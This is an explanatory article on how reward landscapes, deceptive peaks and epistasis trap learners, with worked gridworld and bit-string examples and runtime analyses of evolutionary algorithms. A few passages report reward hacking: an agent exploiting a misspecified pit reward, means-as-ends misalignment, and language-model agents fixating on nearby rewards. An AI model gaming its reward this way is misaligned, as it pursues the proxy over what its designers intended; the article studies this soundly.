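# When reward landscapes trap learners in myopic heuristics instead of global models

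## Reward landscapes, local search, and heuristics versus models

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Because these adjustments are usually small, the program can settle on a simple rule that does well in training and fails elsewhere, even though a better program exists. Some of the vocabulary for explaining this comes from evolutionary computation, a related field in which programs evolve candidate solutions by mutation and selection. Researchers in that field picture the candidates as points on a landscape whose height is reward, which they call "fitness".

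### Agents, policies and return

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online tutorial, describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called a policy, which may be deterministic or may assign a probability to each action and draw one at random according to those probabilities. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters.

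What the agent should maximise is the sum of rewards over a whole run, which the field calls the return. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Since both the policy and the environment may be random, the goal is to maximise the expected return, J. The optimal policy has the highest J, and the regret of any other policy is the difference between that J and its own.

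Murphy calls an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because only the next reward counts for it. A myopic heuristic is instead short-sighted in the cues it uses, and even an agent with γ close to 1 can learn one.

Policy gradient methods are the most direct way to raise J by small steps. Write θ for the policy's parameters and α for a small step size. Each update is

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ),

where ∇J(θ) is the direction in which J rises fastest. The agent cannot see that direction, so it estimates it from experience. It runs the current policy, checks for each action whether the return beat what the policy earns on average from that state, and shifts probability towards the actions that did better and away from those that did worse.

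The weakness is that the policy generates its own training data. The tutorial's later page, OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, warns that the policy typically becomes less random during training and may get trapped in a local optimum. An action whose probability has dropped close to zero rarely appears in the data, so the learner gathers little evidence in its favour. A common countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping action choices random.

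### Landscapes over two bits

Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* defines a landscape as a map from a set of configurations, such as genomes or bit strings, to the real numbers, along with some notion of which configurations are near each other. In a reward landscape, the configurations are policies, each policy is mapped to its expected reward, and a rule determines which policies are neighbours.

The smallest interesting case has four solutions, each made of two bits. Let two solutions be neighbours when they differ in one bit, and consider three ways of handing out reward:

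| Solution | Neighbours | Additive reward | Two-peaked reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01, 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 00, 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 00, 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 01, 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The additive reward gives one point for each 1, whatever the other bit is, so a learner that accepts any improvement reaches 11 from anywhere. Under the two-peaked reward, 00 is a local optimum because its neighbours, 01 and 10, both earn less, though 11 earns more. These neighbours form the fitness valley between the peaks. To reach 11 from 00, a learner must either accept a loss or flip both bits at once. The time it takes to make such a jump by chance grows steeply with the number of bits that have to change together.

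Under the sparse reward, 00, 01 and 10 form a plateau, so no step from 00 changes the reward. A learner that accepts only improvements stops at 00, while one that also accepts ties drifts to 01 or 10 and finds 11 from there. The drift is short with two bits, but with a hundred bits and a reward for a single string, the plateau contains about 10³⁰ strings.

Epistasis, in which the effect of one change depends on which other changes have already happened, is absent from the additive column and present in the other two. Under the two-peaked reward, flipping the first bit of 00 loses 2 points, but the same flip applied to 01 gains 3. The second bit behaves in the same way. Geneticists call this pattern, in which each change reverses the sign of the other's effect, reciprocal sign epistasis. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (Ghafari, Castro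 Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known results that a landscape with more than one peak must contain this pattern, and that one with K peaks must contain it at least K − 1 times. The pattern doesn't guarantee more than one peak, because in a larger landscape a third change may open a path around the loss. Researchers therefore use random landscapes with adjustable interactions, such as the NK model, to study how many peaks are typical.

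A landscape is deceptive when local improvements lead away from the best solution, which is a stronger property than having several peaks. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, trace the term to work on evolutionary algorithms that move away from the best overall solution when they combine good partial ones. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's looser definition of a deceptive objective as one "actively pointing the wrong way".

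A randomised policy makes the idea concrete. Suppose a policy sets each bit to 1 with probability p, independently, and receives the two-peaked reward. Its expected reward is

J(p) = 2(1 − p)² + 3p²,

and the slope of J is 10p − 4. Below p = 0.4 the slope is negative, so the policy gradient lowers p. A learner that starts at p = 0.3 earns 1.25 on average and climbs steadily to 2 at p = 0, with every update an improvement and every update taking it further from the 3 points available at p = 1. A learner that starts with a fair coin, at p = 0.5, goes the other way and finds the best solution. An entropy bonus pushes p towards 0.5, so a strong enough bonus would carry the first learner over the dip. Here at least, whether the landscape misleads depends on where the learner begins.

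Gravina and colleagues also report an earlier argument that deceptive functions cannot have low epistasis, but functions with high epistasis need not be deceptive. The sparse column is an example of high epistasis without deception, because neither bit is worth anything without the other, but no improvement leads away from 11.

All of this depends on which points count as neighbours. If a learner may flip both bits in one step, 00 and 11 become neighbours and the local optimum at 00 disappears, even though the rewards are the same. Jones's *One Operator, One Landscape* ties each landscape to the operator, or kind of step, that a search algorithm uses.

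Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring*, prove how much the choice of moves can matter. One of their problems is to find the smallest set of points in a network such that every point is in the set or next to a member of it. If the network is a hub with five outer points attached, the best answer is the hub alone. The five outer points together are also a valid answer, and they are a local optimum if the only moves are adding or removing one point, because adding the hub makes the set larger and removing an outer point leaves that point uncovered. If swaps are also allowed, the search can exchange one outer point for the hub, which keeps the size at five, and then remove the other outer points one by one. Gasse and colleagues show that on every tree-shaped network, allowing swaps merges all local optima into a single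 plateau of best solutions, whereas with only single additions and removals, most trees have inferior local optima.

### Heuristics, models and the same reward

A myopic heuristic is a simple rule that uses local or incidental cues and is right only in situations that were common in training. A global model is a representation of how the task works that yields right actions even in situations that were rare or absent in training. Both definitions are based on behaviour and leave open how a network is organised internally. The strength of any claim that an agent has a global model therefore depends on the range of situations in which someone has tested it, since a large enough collection of heuristics will pass any fixed list of tests.

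*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a small teaching environment that makes the difference easy to see. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid from (0,0) to a goal in the opposite corner, (4,4). Two cells are walls, and two others, at (1,3) and (3,1), are pits that end the episode. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. With γ = 0.95, the best route takes eight moves and has a return of 6.38.

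Suppose one agent has memorised eight moves that run through the centre of the grid, and another works out a route from the positions of the walls, pits and goal. Both earn 6.38 on this grid, the maximum return. If the pit at (1,3) is moved to the centre, the second agent takes an eight-move route along the edge, which is still open. The first agent walks into the pit on its fourth move, for a return of about −8.86.

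Training on the original grid alone cannot distinguish between these two agents, because it compares only their rewards, which are identical. Adding a little variety may not change much. If the altered grid appears in one training episode out of a thousand, the memorised list averages about 6.365, against 6.38 for the better policy. This gap favours the better policy, but it comes entirely from that one episode in a thousand, and ordinary noise in the reward estimates can easily hide it. Which policy emerges then depends largely on other things, such as which one the learner finds first or which is easier for the network to represent.

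A learner can end up with a heuristic in two situations. In the first, a policy with clearly higher training reward exists, but the learner's steps do not reach it. In the second, the heuristic earns the same or nearly the same training reward as the right solution, so training does little or nothing to replace it. Heuristics that pursue a proxy goal, one that usually coincides with the real goal, often fall into the second group.

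Deception can explain how a learner gets stuck, but not why it settles on one of several solutions that tie for the highest training reward, since there is no higher reward for the landscape to lead it away from. Gasse and colleagues call a landscape equimodal when all its local optima are equally good. A patient hill climber always reaches the highest training reward on such a landscape, but may still learn the memorised route.

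A stuck learner needs a way to reach the better policy, such as more exploration, larger steps, or a different starting point. When two policies earn exactly the same reward, more exploration of the same tasks doesn't help, because the rewards stay equal. The tasks themselves have to change, for instance through a curriculum, which is a deliberate choice or ordering of training situations, that includes cases where the heuristic fails. The difference between the two situations is one of degree, since a learner can be stuck just below the maximum reward. The size of the gap relative to the noise then matters.

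### The pit gridworld

Jueng's grid also gives a clear example of a stuck learner. Students can edit the rewards through the interface. With a pit reward of +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs.

The agent uses Q-learning rather than a policy gradient method. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), one for each action a in each state s. After every move, it shifts the estimate for the state and action it just used towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Value therefore spreads backwards from rewarding cells, roughly one cell per visit. In these experiments, the agent picks a random action with probability 0.3 and otherwise the action with the highest estimate.

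The nearest pit is four moves from the start and the goal is eight. For the pit the return is three step costs followed by the discounted 5:

−0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 5 × 0.95³ ≈ 4.00

For the goal it is seven step costs followed by the discounted 10:

−0.1(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 10 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 6.38

The agent therefore does worse than it could under the reward as written, with a regret of about 2.38. Jueng confirmed this with value iteration, which computes the exact optimal policy when the environment's rules are known. An agent following the optimal policy on the edited grid still walks to the goal.

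The agent failed because it did not explore enough. The pit is close, and falling into it ends the episode, so the agent finds the 5 points early and loses the chance to go on and find the 10. Once its estimates favour the pit, the agent tends to follow a random step off the route with deliberate steps back. Every training episode ended in a pit, so the table contained no reward from the goal to spread backwards. Jueng calls the result premature convergence to a local optimum. The term is loose, because Q-learning does not step between neighbouring policies, and in theory it finds the optimal policy on a grid like this if it keeps trying every action in every state for long enough. These runs ended after 600 episodes with the agent still trapped, and such traps usually arise from practical limits like this one.

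The short route to the pit and the long route to the goal have equal returns when the pit reward is about 7.77. Above that value, the route to the pit is worth more. At +20, the optimal policy heads for a pit, with a return of 16.86, and Q-learning found that policy in all ten runs. The fault lies in the reward rather than the search, because the reward makes the unwanted behaviour optimal. Without discounting, the threshold rises to 9.6.

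The agent heads for a pit at both +5 and +20, so the two failures look the same. Jueng at first mistook the +5 result for reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly written reward. Better exploration would help the agent at +5 towards the goal, but at +20, where the reward itself is at fault, it would only make the agent more reliable at finding pits. A misspecified reward can also be subtler than a bonus for falling into a pit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means as though it were an end, even slightly, can produce severe misalignment. The danger arises when the agent cannot often visit the states that are rewarding in themselves, but can keep returning to states that are valuable mainly for what they lead to.

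Value iteration is infeasible for most tasks of any size, but we can sometimes reason about the optimal policy without it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes such a case in MysteryPath, a task where the agent has to keep to a hidden path. The experimenters added a small penalty for each step off the path. A perfect agent never steps off, so the penalty doesn't change the optimal policy. Yet success fell to zero for every network architecture they tried. The agents had learned to stay on cells they knew were safe until time ran out.

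The agents still chose their actions highly randomly, but they were choosing among safe cells, which counts against the idea that randomness by itself amounts to exploration. Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations returned two of the architectures to success rates of 0.55 to 0.60, the same level as without the penalty. The two bonuses, one 2.6 times the per-step penalty and the other 0.3 times, worked equally well on the architecture where the experimenters compared them. A matched penalty did not cause the same damage in another task, where agents had nowhere to wait without being penalized.

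Skills a learner already has can also narrow its search. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models trained in gridworlds went for the nearest reward, which they could already locate from the grid, and became stuck in that strategy. In a task that required completing laps of a course, they never sampled the best policy. Increasing the models' size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not fix the problem.

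## Bit strings with deceptive peaks: how long escape takes

Two bits are enough to show a local optimum, a plateau and a fitness valley, but not how quickly search time grows with the size of these obstacles. Researchers in evolutionary computation study this growth on longer strings, using functions with one obstacle of a chosen size. These functions are far more regular than random NK landscapes, so researchers can calculate how long a search takes. They usually measure time in evaluations, each of which computes the score of one string.

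### Five functions and a simple search

Write |x| for the number of ones in a string x of n bits. OneMax scores a string by |x|, so every flip from 0 to 1 gains a point. Jump_k follows the same slope until k zeros remain and then has a gap. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, define it as

Jump_k(x) = |x| + k if |x| ≤ n − k or |x| = n, and n − |x| otherwise.

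Inside the gap, each additional 1 lowers the score, but the all-ones string has the highest score. Trap is the extreme case k = n. Its score is the number of zeros, except that the all-ones string scores highest. Cliff_d equals |x| up to n − d ones and |x| − d + ½ beyond that, so the score drops once and then rises. The needle-in-a-haystack function, or Needle, assigns 1 to a single string and 0 to all others.

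With n = 100, k = d = 3, and the needle at the string of all ones, the scores are:

| Number of ones | OneMax | Jump₃ | Cliff₃ | Trap | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 96 | 96 | 99 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| 97 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 2 | 95.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 96.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 103 | 97.5 | 200 | 1 |

The standard search method for such problems is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA, which keeps one parent and makes one child at a time:

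1. Start with a random string.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n.
3. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, keep the copy. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Return to step 2.

The copy differs from the original by one bit on average, but any number of bits may flip. This algorithm is elitist, meaning it never replaces its best solution with a worse one.

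OneMax is easy for the (1+1) EA. From an n-bit string with i ones, the chance of an improvement is at least (n − i)/(en), where e ≈ 2.718, and adding up the expected waiting times gives a total of order n log n. With 100 bits, climbing from 50 ones to 97 takes at most about 725 evaluations on average.

### The wait at the edge of the gap

On Jump₃ that climb ends at a local optimum with 97 ones and a score of 100. Adding one or two ones would lower the score to 2 or 1, so the algorithm rejects those copies. To make progress it has to flip all three remaining zeros in one copy and leave the other 97 bits alone. For general k the probability of this is

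(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k).

The second factor is close to 1/e when k is much smaller than n, so the expected wait is about e·n^k evaluations. For n = 100 and k = 3, that is about 2.7 million, several thousand times longer than the climb. Because the algorithm accepts ties, it may drift to other strings with 97 ones, but those are also three flips from the optimum, so the drift doesn't shorten the wait.

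Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the wait by about 100. At k = 10 it is about 2.5 × 10²⁰ evaluations.

On the Trap function, nearly every run climbs to the string of all zeros. To reach the optimum, the string of all ones, a run must then flip all n bits in a single mutation. When each bit flips with probability 1/n, this happens with probability 1/nⁿ, so the expected wait for 100 bits is 10²⁰⁰ evaluations.

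Needle is far easier than Trap, even though it gives the search no information. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) note in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* that the best possible method on Needle takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ + ½ evaluations on average, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. Trying strings in random order without repeats achieves this. The (1+1) EA moves across the plateau at random, and because its mutations are symmetric, it visits every string equally often in the long run. It therefore also finds the needle in a time of order 2ⁿ. Following the score on Trap is thus much worse than ignoring it. The same holds for the (1+1) EA on a 100-bit Jump function once k reaches 15.

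A search can cross a plateau quickly if the plateau is narrow. Suppose that eleven strings with equal scores form a corridor, each one flip from the next, and that every string outside it scores far lower. A search that flips one random bit at a time is then equally likely to move forwards or backwards. Crossing the corridor takes about 110 moves. Each move takes about 50 evaluations, because most flips leave the corridor and are rejected, so the total is about 5,500 evaluations. If the strings between the two ends formed a valley instead, the (1+1) EA would have to flip all ten bits at once, which takes 2.5 × 10²⁰ evaluations.

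### Longer jumps

The simplest remedy is to flip more bits per copy. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance of crossing the gap is p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), which is largest at p = k/n. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) report in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that any rate between 2/n and k/n gives a speed-up at least exponential in k over the usual rate of 1/n.

The searcher usually doesn't know k, and a rate suited to a wide gap flips too many correct bits when the gap is narrow. Doerr, Le and colleagues solve this by drawing a new rate for every copy from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which small rates are common but large ones are not very rare. In *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021), the algorithm picks a whole number a between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to a^(−β) for some constant β > 1, and then flips each bit with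 probability a/n.

For 100 bits and β = 1.5, the formulas give these expected waits at the edge of the gap:

| Flip probability per bit | Gap of 3 bits | Gap of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.7 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3/100 | 0.7 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10/100 | 27 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The heavy-tailed rate is within a factor of ten of the best rate in both columns, though it is never the best. Doerr, Le and colleagues prove that for every gap size k, the loss is at most a small polynomial in k. Even so, 10¹⁵ evaluations take a long time. Larger mutations shrink the base of the exponential but leave k in the exponent.

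The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm roughly halves the exponent. In each round it makes λ copies of its current string, flips the same large number of randomly chosen bits in each, and keeps the copy with the highest score. It then makes λ mixtures of that copy and the original, taking most bits from the original. On Jump, the first stage works because flipping many bits leaves a copy with few enough ones to be below the gap, where more ones mean a higher score. A copy that has turned on all k missing bits therefore scores highest even though it has lost ones elsewhere, and the second stage can restore those from the original.

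*Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) cites an earlier bound on this method's escape time of about (n/k)^(k/2), times a factor exponential in k, and tightens it by a factor of roughly 2^k for large k. Much of the method's success comes from the shape of Jump, where the score becomes informative again a short distance from the peak.

### Combining different solutions

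Crossover creates a child from two parents, typically by taking each bit from either parent with equal probability. Suppose two strings at the edge of a Jump gap have their k zeros in different places. They differ in 2k positions, where exactly one parent has a 1, and both have 1s everywhere else. The child is therefore all ones with probability 4^(−k). If ordinary mutation follows and must leave the child unchanged, producing the all-ones string from such parents takes about 175 crossovers on average for k = 3 and 2.9 million for k = 10, with 100-bit strings.

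These figures depend on having two such parents. A population that reaches the edge tends to fill up with near-copies of whichever member got there first, and crossing near-copies produces more near-copies. The main problem is therefore keeping the population diverse. For over twenty years, researchers could prove the full speed-up only for algorithms that rarely used crossover or had extra mechanisms to preserve diversity. For the standard genetic algorithm with frequent crossover, *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) cites a bound of order n^k / min(μ, n/log n), where μ is the population size. This bound improves on n^k by less than a factor of n. The paper also proves that crossover already helps when μ is a constant.

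Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, showed that the population of a slightly modified algorithm settles at nearly the greatest possible diversity if the population size μ is at least of order kn and the crossover probability p_c is at most of order 1/k. The running time is then of order μn log k + 4^k/p_c.

Opris and Antipov (2026) instead change how the algorithm picks parents. If it regularly crosses the two most distant members of the population, it solves Jump_k in an expected time of order k·4^k·n log n. Earlier proofs had treated crossover as neutral or harmful to diversity and relied on mutation to increase diversity. In Opris and Antipov's analysis, mutation occasionally creates a more distant pair, and crossover then creates more pairs at the same distance, so the population is unlikely to lose that distance before a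 still more distant pair appears. Their proof requires a population size that grows like 4^k log n, which is large even for moderate k.

Crossover also benefits from the position of Jump's optimum. The string of all ones lies in the middle of the ring of local optima, so almost every member of the population has almost every correct bit. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) describes a variant in which the optimum is an unknown string anywhere in the gap. Any method must then try at least half of the strings in the gap on average, which is about a trillion evaluations for 100 bits and k = 10. The fast crossover bounds need not apply to this variant.

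### Going down to get across

Non-elitist algorithms can cross a valley on foot, because they sometimes accept a worse solution. The Metropolis algorithm flips one random bit at a time. It accepts every change that doesn't lower the score, and accepts a loss of δ with probability e^(−δ/T), where the temperature T controls its tolerance for losses. A second method comes from population genetics. In the regime called strong selection, weak mutation (SSWM), each new mutation either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next appears. A change in score of Δ succeeds with probability

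(1 − e^(−2βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔ)),

where N is the population size and β the strength of selection. Unlike Metropolis, this rule often rejects small improvements.

In *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017) separated the effects of a valley's length and depth by placing valleys along corridors like the one above. The (1+1) EA has to jump over all the lower strings, so its time is exponential in the valley's length but does not depend on its depth. The time for Metropolis and SSWM depends mainly on depth. The acceptance probabilities of successive losses multiply, so a descent of total depth D multiplies the time by about e^(D/T), whether it takes one step or ten.

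In the ten-flip corridor on 100 bits, with a valley that slopes evenly down to the middle and up again, Metropolis at T = 1 needs about 10,400 evaluations if the valley is 2 points deep, less than twice the time for a flat corridor. If the valley is 20 points deep, Metropolis needs about 10¹¹. The (1+1) EA needs 2.5 × 10²⁰ in both cases. Oliveto and colleagues also proved that Metropolis and SSWM can cross a long series of valleys efficiently if each is shallow.

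Most landscapes have no corridor to keep the search on course. On Cliff, Metropolis needs to accept only one loss to reach a slope that rises all the way to the optimum, but it can easily step back off that slope. On Cliff₃, after the step from 97 to 98 ones, 98 of the 100 possible flips turn a 1 back into a 0. Each of these raises the score from 95.5 to 97, so Metropolis accepts it. Only the other two flips lead towards the optimum. At 99 ones, only one flip is right, and Metropolis accepts some of the 99 wrong ones even though each lowers the score by a point. Lowering the temperature prevents these mistakes but makes the first step off the cliff rarer. At the best temperature, the wait at the edge is about 3.0 million evaluations, slightly worse than the 2.7 million of the (1+1) EA.

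Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, found the same pattern across a broader family of cliffs, in which the size of the drop and the distance to the optimum vary separately. Even at its best temperature, Metropolis is at most a constant factor faster than a (1+1) EA with a well-chosen mutation rate, and for most drop sizes it is slower. In runs on 150 bits with a drop of 3 points, Metropolis was clearly slower than all four evolutionary algorithms it was compared with, at all three temperatures shown. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, proved that on Cliff_d with large d, SSWM improves on the (1+1) EA's n^d runtime by a factor exponential in d, though its runtime is still very long.

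Jump is harder than Cliff for the Metropolis algorithm. The first step into the gap of Jump₃ lowers fitness by 98 points, and fitness inside the gap increases toward the local optimum.

Accepting losses helps when the losses are small and few moves lead back to the trap. Wang and colleagues study a function that reads a string in blocks of two bits from the left. Each leading 11 block earns 2 points. The first block that is not 11 earns 1 point if it is 00 and nothing if it is 01 or 10, so every such 00 block is a small trap. Any elitist algorithm that keeps one string and flips random bits needs on the order of n³ evaluations, because it has to flip two particular bits together in block after block. Metropolis can give up the single point and usually fixes the block one bit at a time, so it needs only on the order of n² evaluations. It rarely breaks a much earlier block, because doing so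 would lose many points.

Dang and Lehre (2026), in *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, generalise this condition to populations. They call a deceptive region sparse if a random string at a given distance is unlikely to fall in it, and a valley dense if each of its strings has many neighbours that are in the valley or better. Mutation then moves most offspring out of a deceptive region but leaves many of a valley's offspring in the valley or better. With suitable settings, non-elitist algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time, including some on which every elitist algorithm needs exponential time. If the deceptive regions are too common relative to the density of the valleys, the class includes problems that no method can solve efficiently.

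The settings matter because a non-elitist population can also lose good solutions. *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) reports that large mutation rates are particularly harmful to these algorithms. Flipping more bits at once therefore doesn't always combine well with accepting worse solutions, although in preliminary experiments Doerr and colleagues got better results on Cliff when they let Metropolis flip several bits at once.

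### What changes when a policy learns by gradient

The bounds above rest on assumptions that a neural network trained by policy gradient violates, beginning with the discrete bits. Suppose a policy sets each of 100 bits to 1 independently with probability p and receives the Trap score. Its expected reward is

J(p) = 100(1 − p) + 200p¹⁰⁰,

which is smooth, but its slope is negative until p reaches about 0.95. A learner that starts with fair coins slides to p = 0. On the two-peaked landscape of two bits, a strong entropy bonus could carry a learner over the dip. Here it can't, because it pulls p only towards 0.5. Smoothness alone does not remove the trap.

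A different set of parameters removes the valley. If the policy has one switch that produces all ones with probability q and all zeros otherwise, the expected reward is 100 + 100q, which rises with q. A neural network shares parameters across many decisions, so one update can change many actions together, and two policies that differ in a hundred actions may be close together in training. The number of differing actions is therefore a poor measure of how wide a valley is for a network. Which actions a network can change together depends on its architecture and on what it has already learned.

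Gradient-based learners also violate the assumption of blind mutation. The n^k on Jump comes from guessing which k bits to flip, whereas a gradient adjusts all parameters at once in the direction that raises reward. This helps greatly on a slope like OneMax, but at a deceptive peak the gradient is no help, and the learner has to sample the right actions by luck. If a policy on Jump₃ always sets 97 bits to 1 and sets each of the other three to 1 with probability 0.01, it produces the best string once in a million episodes on average, close to the (1+1) EA's figure. The same arithmetic applies whenever several of a policy's decisions must deviate together to raise reward.

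The policy may even be worse off than the (1+1) EA, which keeps its mutation rate fixed. The policy's expected reward falls as the probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.5, so on average the gradient pushes the probability down. At 0.001, the best string appears once in a billion episodes. However, the basic policy gradient has no step that rejects a worse policy, so a noisy estimate or a large update can lower the expected reward. This makes it non-elitist, but the size of its losses depends on the batch of data and the step size, not on an acceptance rule like that of Metropolis.

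Like gradient training, and unlike the (1+1) EA, SSWM responds more strongly to steeper improvements. Paixão and colleagues tested this preference on a function called Balance, where one half of the string offers large gains that lead to the optimum and the other half offers small gains that lead into a trap. The (1+1) EA accepts both kinds of gain alike and needs more than polynomial time on average. SSWM accepts large gains more often and, with high probability, finds an optimum in polynomial time. The preference helps here because the large gains lead to the optimum, and it would hurt if they led into the trap.

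Finally, the bounds assume that a string gets the same score every time the algorithm evaluates it. In reinforcement learning, the return varies from run to run, opponents may learn too, and designers may change the tasks or, as in novelty search, reward something other than success. A policy may be at a local optimum for one mixture of tasks while small changes would still improve it on another. Changing the mixture can then free a learner without a jump or a loss in score, though it can also create a trap that was absent from the original tasks.

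## Epistasis: how interacting parts make a landscape hard to climb

The Jump and Trap functions depend only on the number of ones, so every bit contributes equally to the obstacle. In most problems, specific parts interact with each other, and obstacles arise wherever those interactions conflict. Geneticists have classified these interactions to work out which mutations can accumulate one at a time. Their classification also applies to any search that changes one part of a solution at a time.

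### Three kinds of interaction

The three kinds of epistasis differ in what one bit does to the effect of flipping another. The last two columns give the gain from changing a bit from 0 to 1, first while the other bit is 0 and then while it is 1:

| Epistasis | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Gain from first bit | Gain from second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
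| Magnitude | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1, +2 | +1, +2 |
| Sign | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1, +1 | +1, +3 |
| Reciprocal sign | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2, +3 | −2, +3 |

Under magnitude epistasis, the size of a gain depends on the other bit, but a good change helps whatever that bit is. Under sign epistasis, a change can help or harm depending on the other bit. This is true of only the first bit in the third row, and of both bits in the last row, which is the two-peaked reward again.

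For a hill climber, the kind of epistasis determines which orders of change lead uphill. The two bits can change in either order to get from 00 to 11. Both orders are uphill at every step in the first two rows, only the one that changes the second bit first is in the third row, and neither is in the last. If d bits have to change, there are d! orders, and sign epistasis can rule out most of them. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on five mutations in a bacterial gene. Of the 120 possible orders, only 18 raised fitness at every step.

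### Peaks, passes and detours

If no two neighbouring strings tie, a landscape with several peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. To see why, consider all routes of single flips from one peak to another, and take the route whose lowest point is as high as possible. Call that lowest point v, and call the strings just before and after it a and b. Both score higher than v, and each differs from it by one flip.

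Making both flips at once turns v into a fourth string, w, which is also a neighbour of a and b. If w scored higher than v, the route could go through w instead, and its lowest point would be higher. The route was already the best one, so w must score lower than v. So a and b are opposite corners of a square whose other two corners, v and w, are both lower, which is the pattern in the last row of the table.

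A landscape with a single peak can contain the same pattern:

| Third bit | First two bits 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The only peak is 110, and it can be reached from 000 by the route 000, 001, 101, 111, 110, where the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The route changes the third bit to 1 in the first step and back to 0 in the last. This detour is needed because the first two bits show reciprocal sign epistasis when the third bit is 0, so changing either one alone lowers the score even though changing both raises it.

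Such detours can be very common. Srivastava and colleagues report that on long strings, a landscape can have a single peak even though almost every pair of bits shows reciprocal sign epistasis, whatever the other bits are. They also cite a result that a landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis but no one-sided sign epistasis must have at least two peaks. The detour above depends on one-sided sign epistasis. While the second bit is 0, setting the first bit loses a point if the third is 0 and gains one if the third is 1, but setting the third bit raises the score whether the first is 0 or 1.

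### Building an NK landscape by hand

In the NK model, each of a string's N bits makes a contribution that depends on its own value and the values of K other bits. The contributions are random numbers, and the string's fitness is their sum.

Take N = 3 and K = 1, and let the first bit depend on the second, the second on the third, and the third on the first. Each bit then needs four random numbers, one for each combination of its own value and its partner's. Whole numbers from 0 to 9 keep the arithmetic simple:

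| Own value, partner's value | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

For the string 101, the first bit is 1 and its partner is 0, which contributes 2. The second bit is 0 and its partner is 1, which contributes 3. The third bit and its partner are both 1, which contributes 9, for a total of 14. The same sum for all eight strings gives:

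| 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 24 |

The landscape has two peaks, 000 and 111. The best pass between them runs through 001, which scores 12 and lies between 000 and 101. These three points form a square with 100, which scores only 9, as it must by the argument about passes.

With K = 0, each bit has only two numbers, one for each of its values. Choosing the larger number for every bit gives the only peak, and a climber reaches it in at most N steps. With K = 2, each bit's contribution depends on the whole string, so each of the eight strings has its own three random numbers and its fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitness. Each string has a 1/4 chance of being fitter than its three neighbours, and therefore a peak, so there are two peaks on average.

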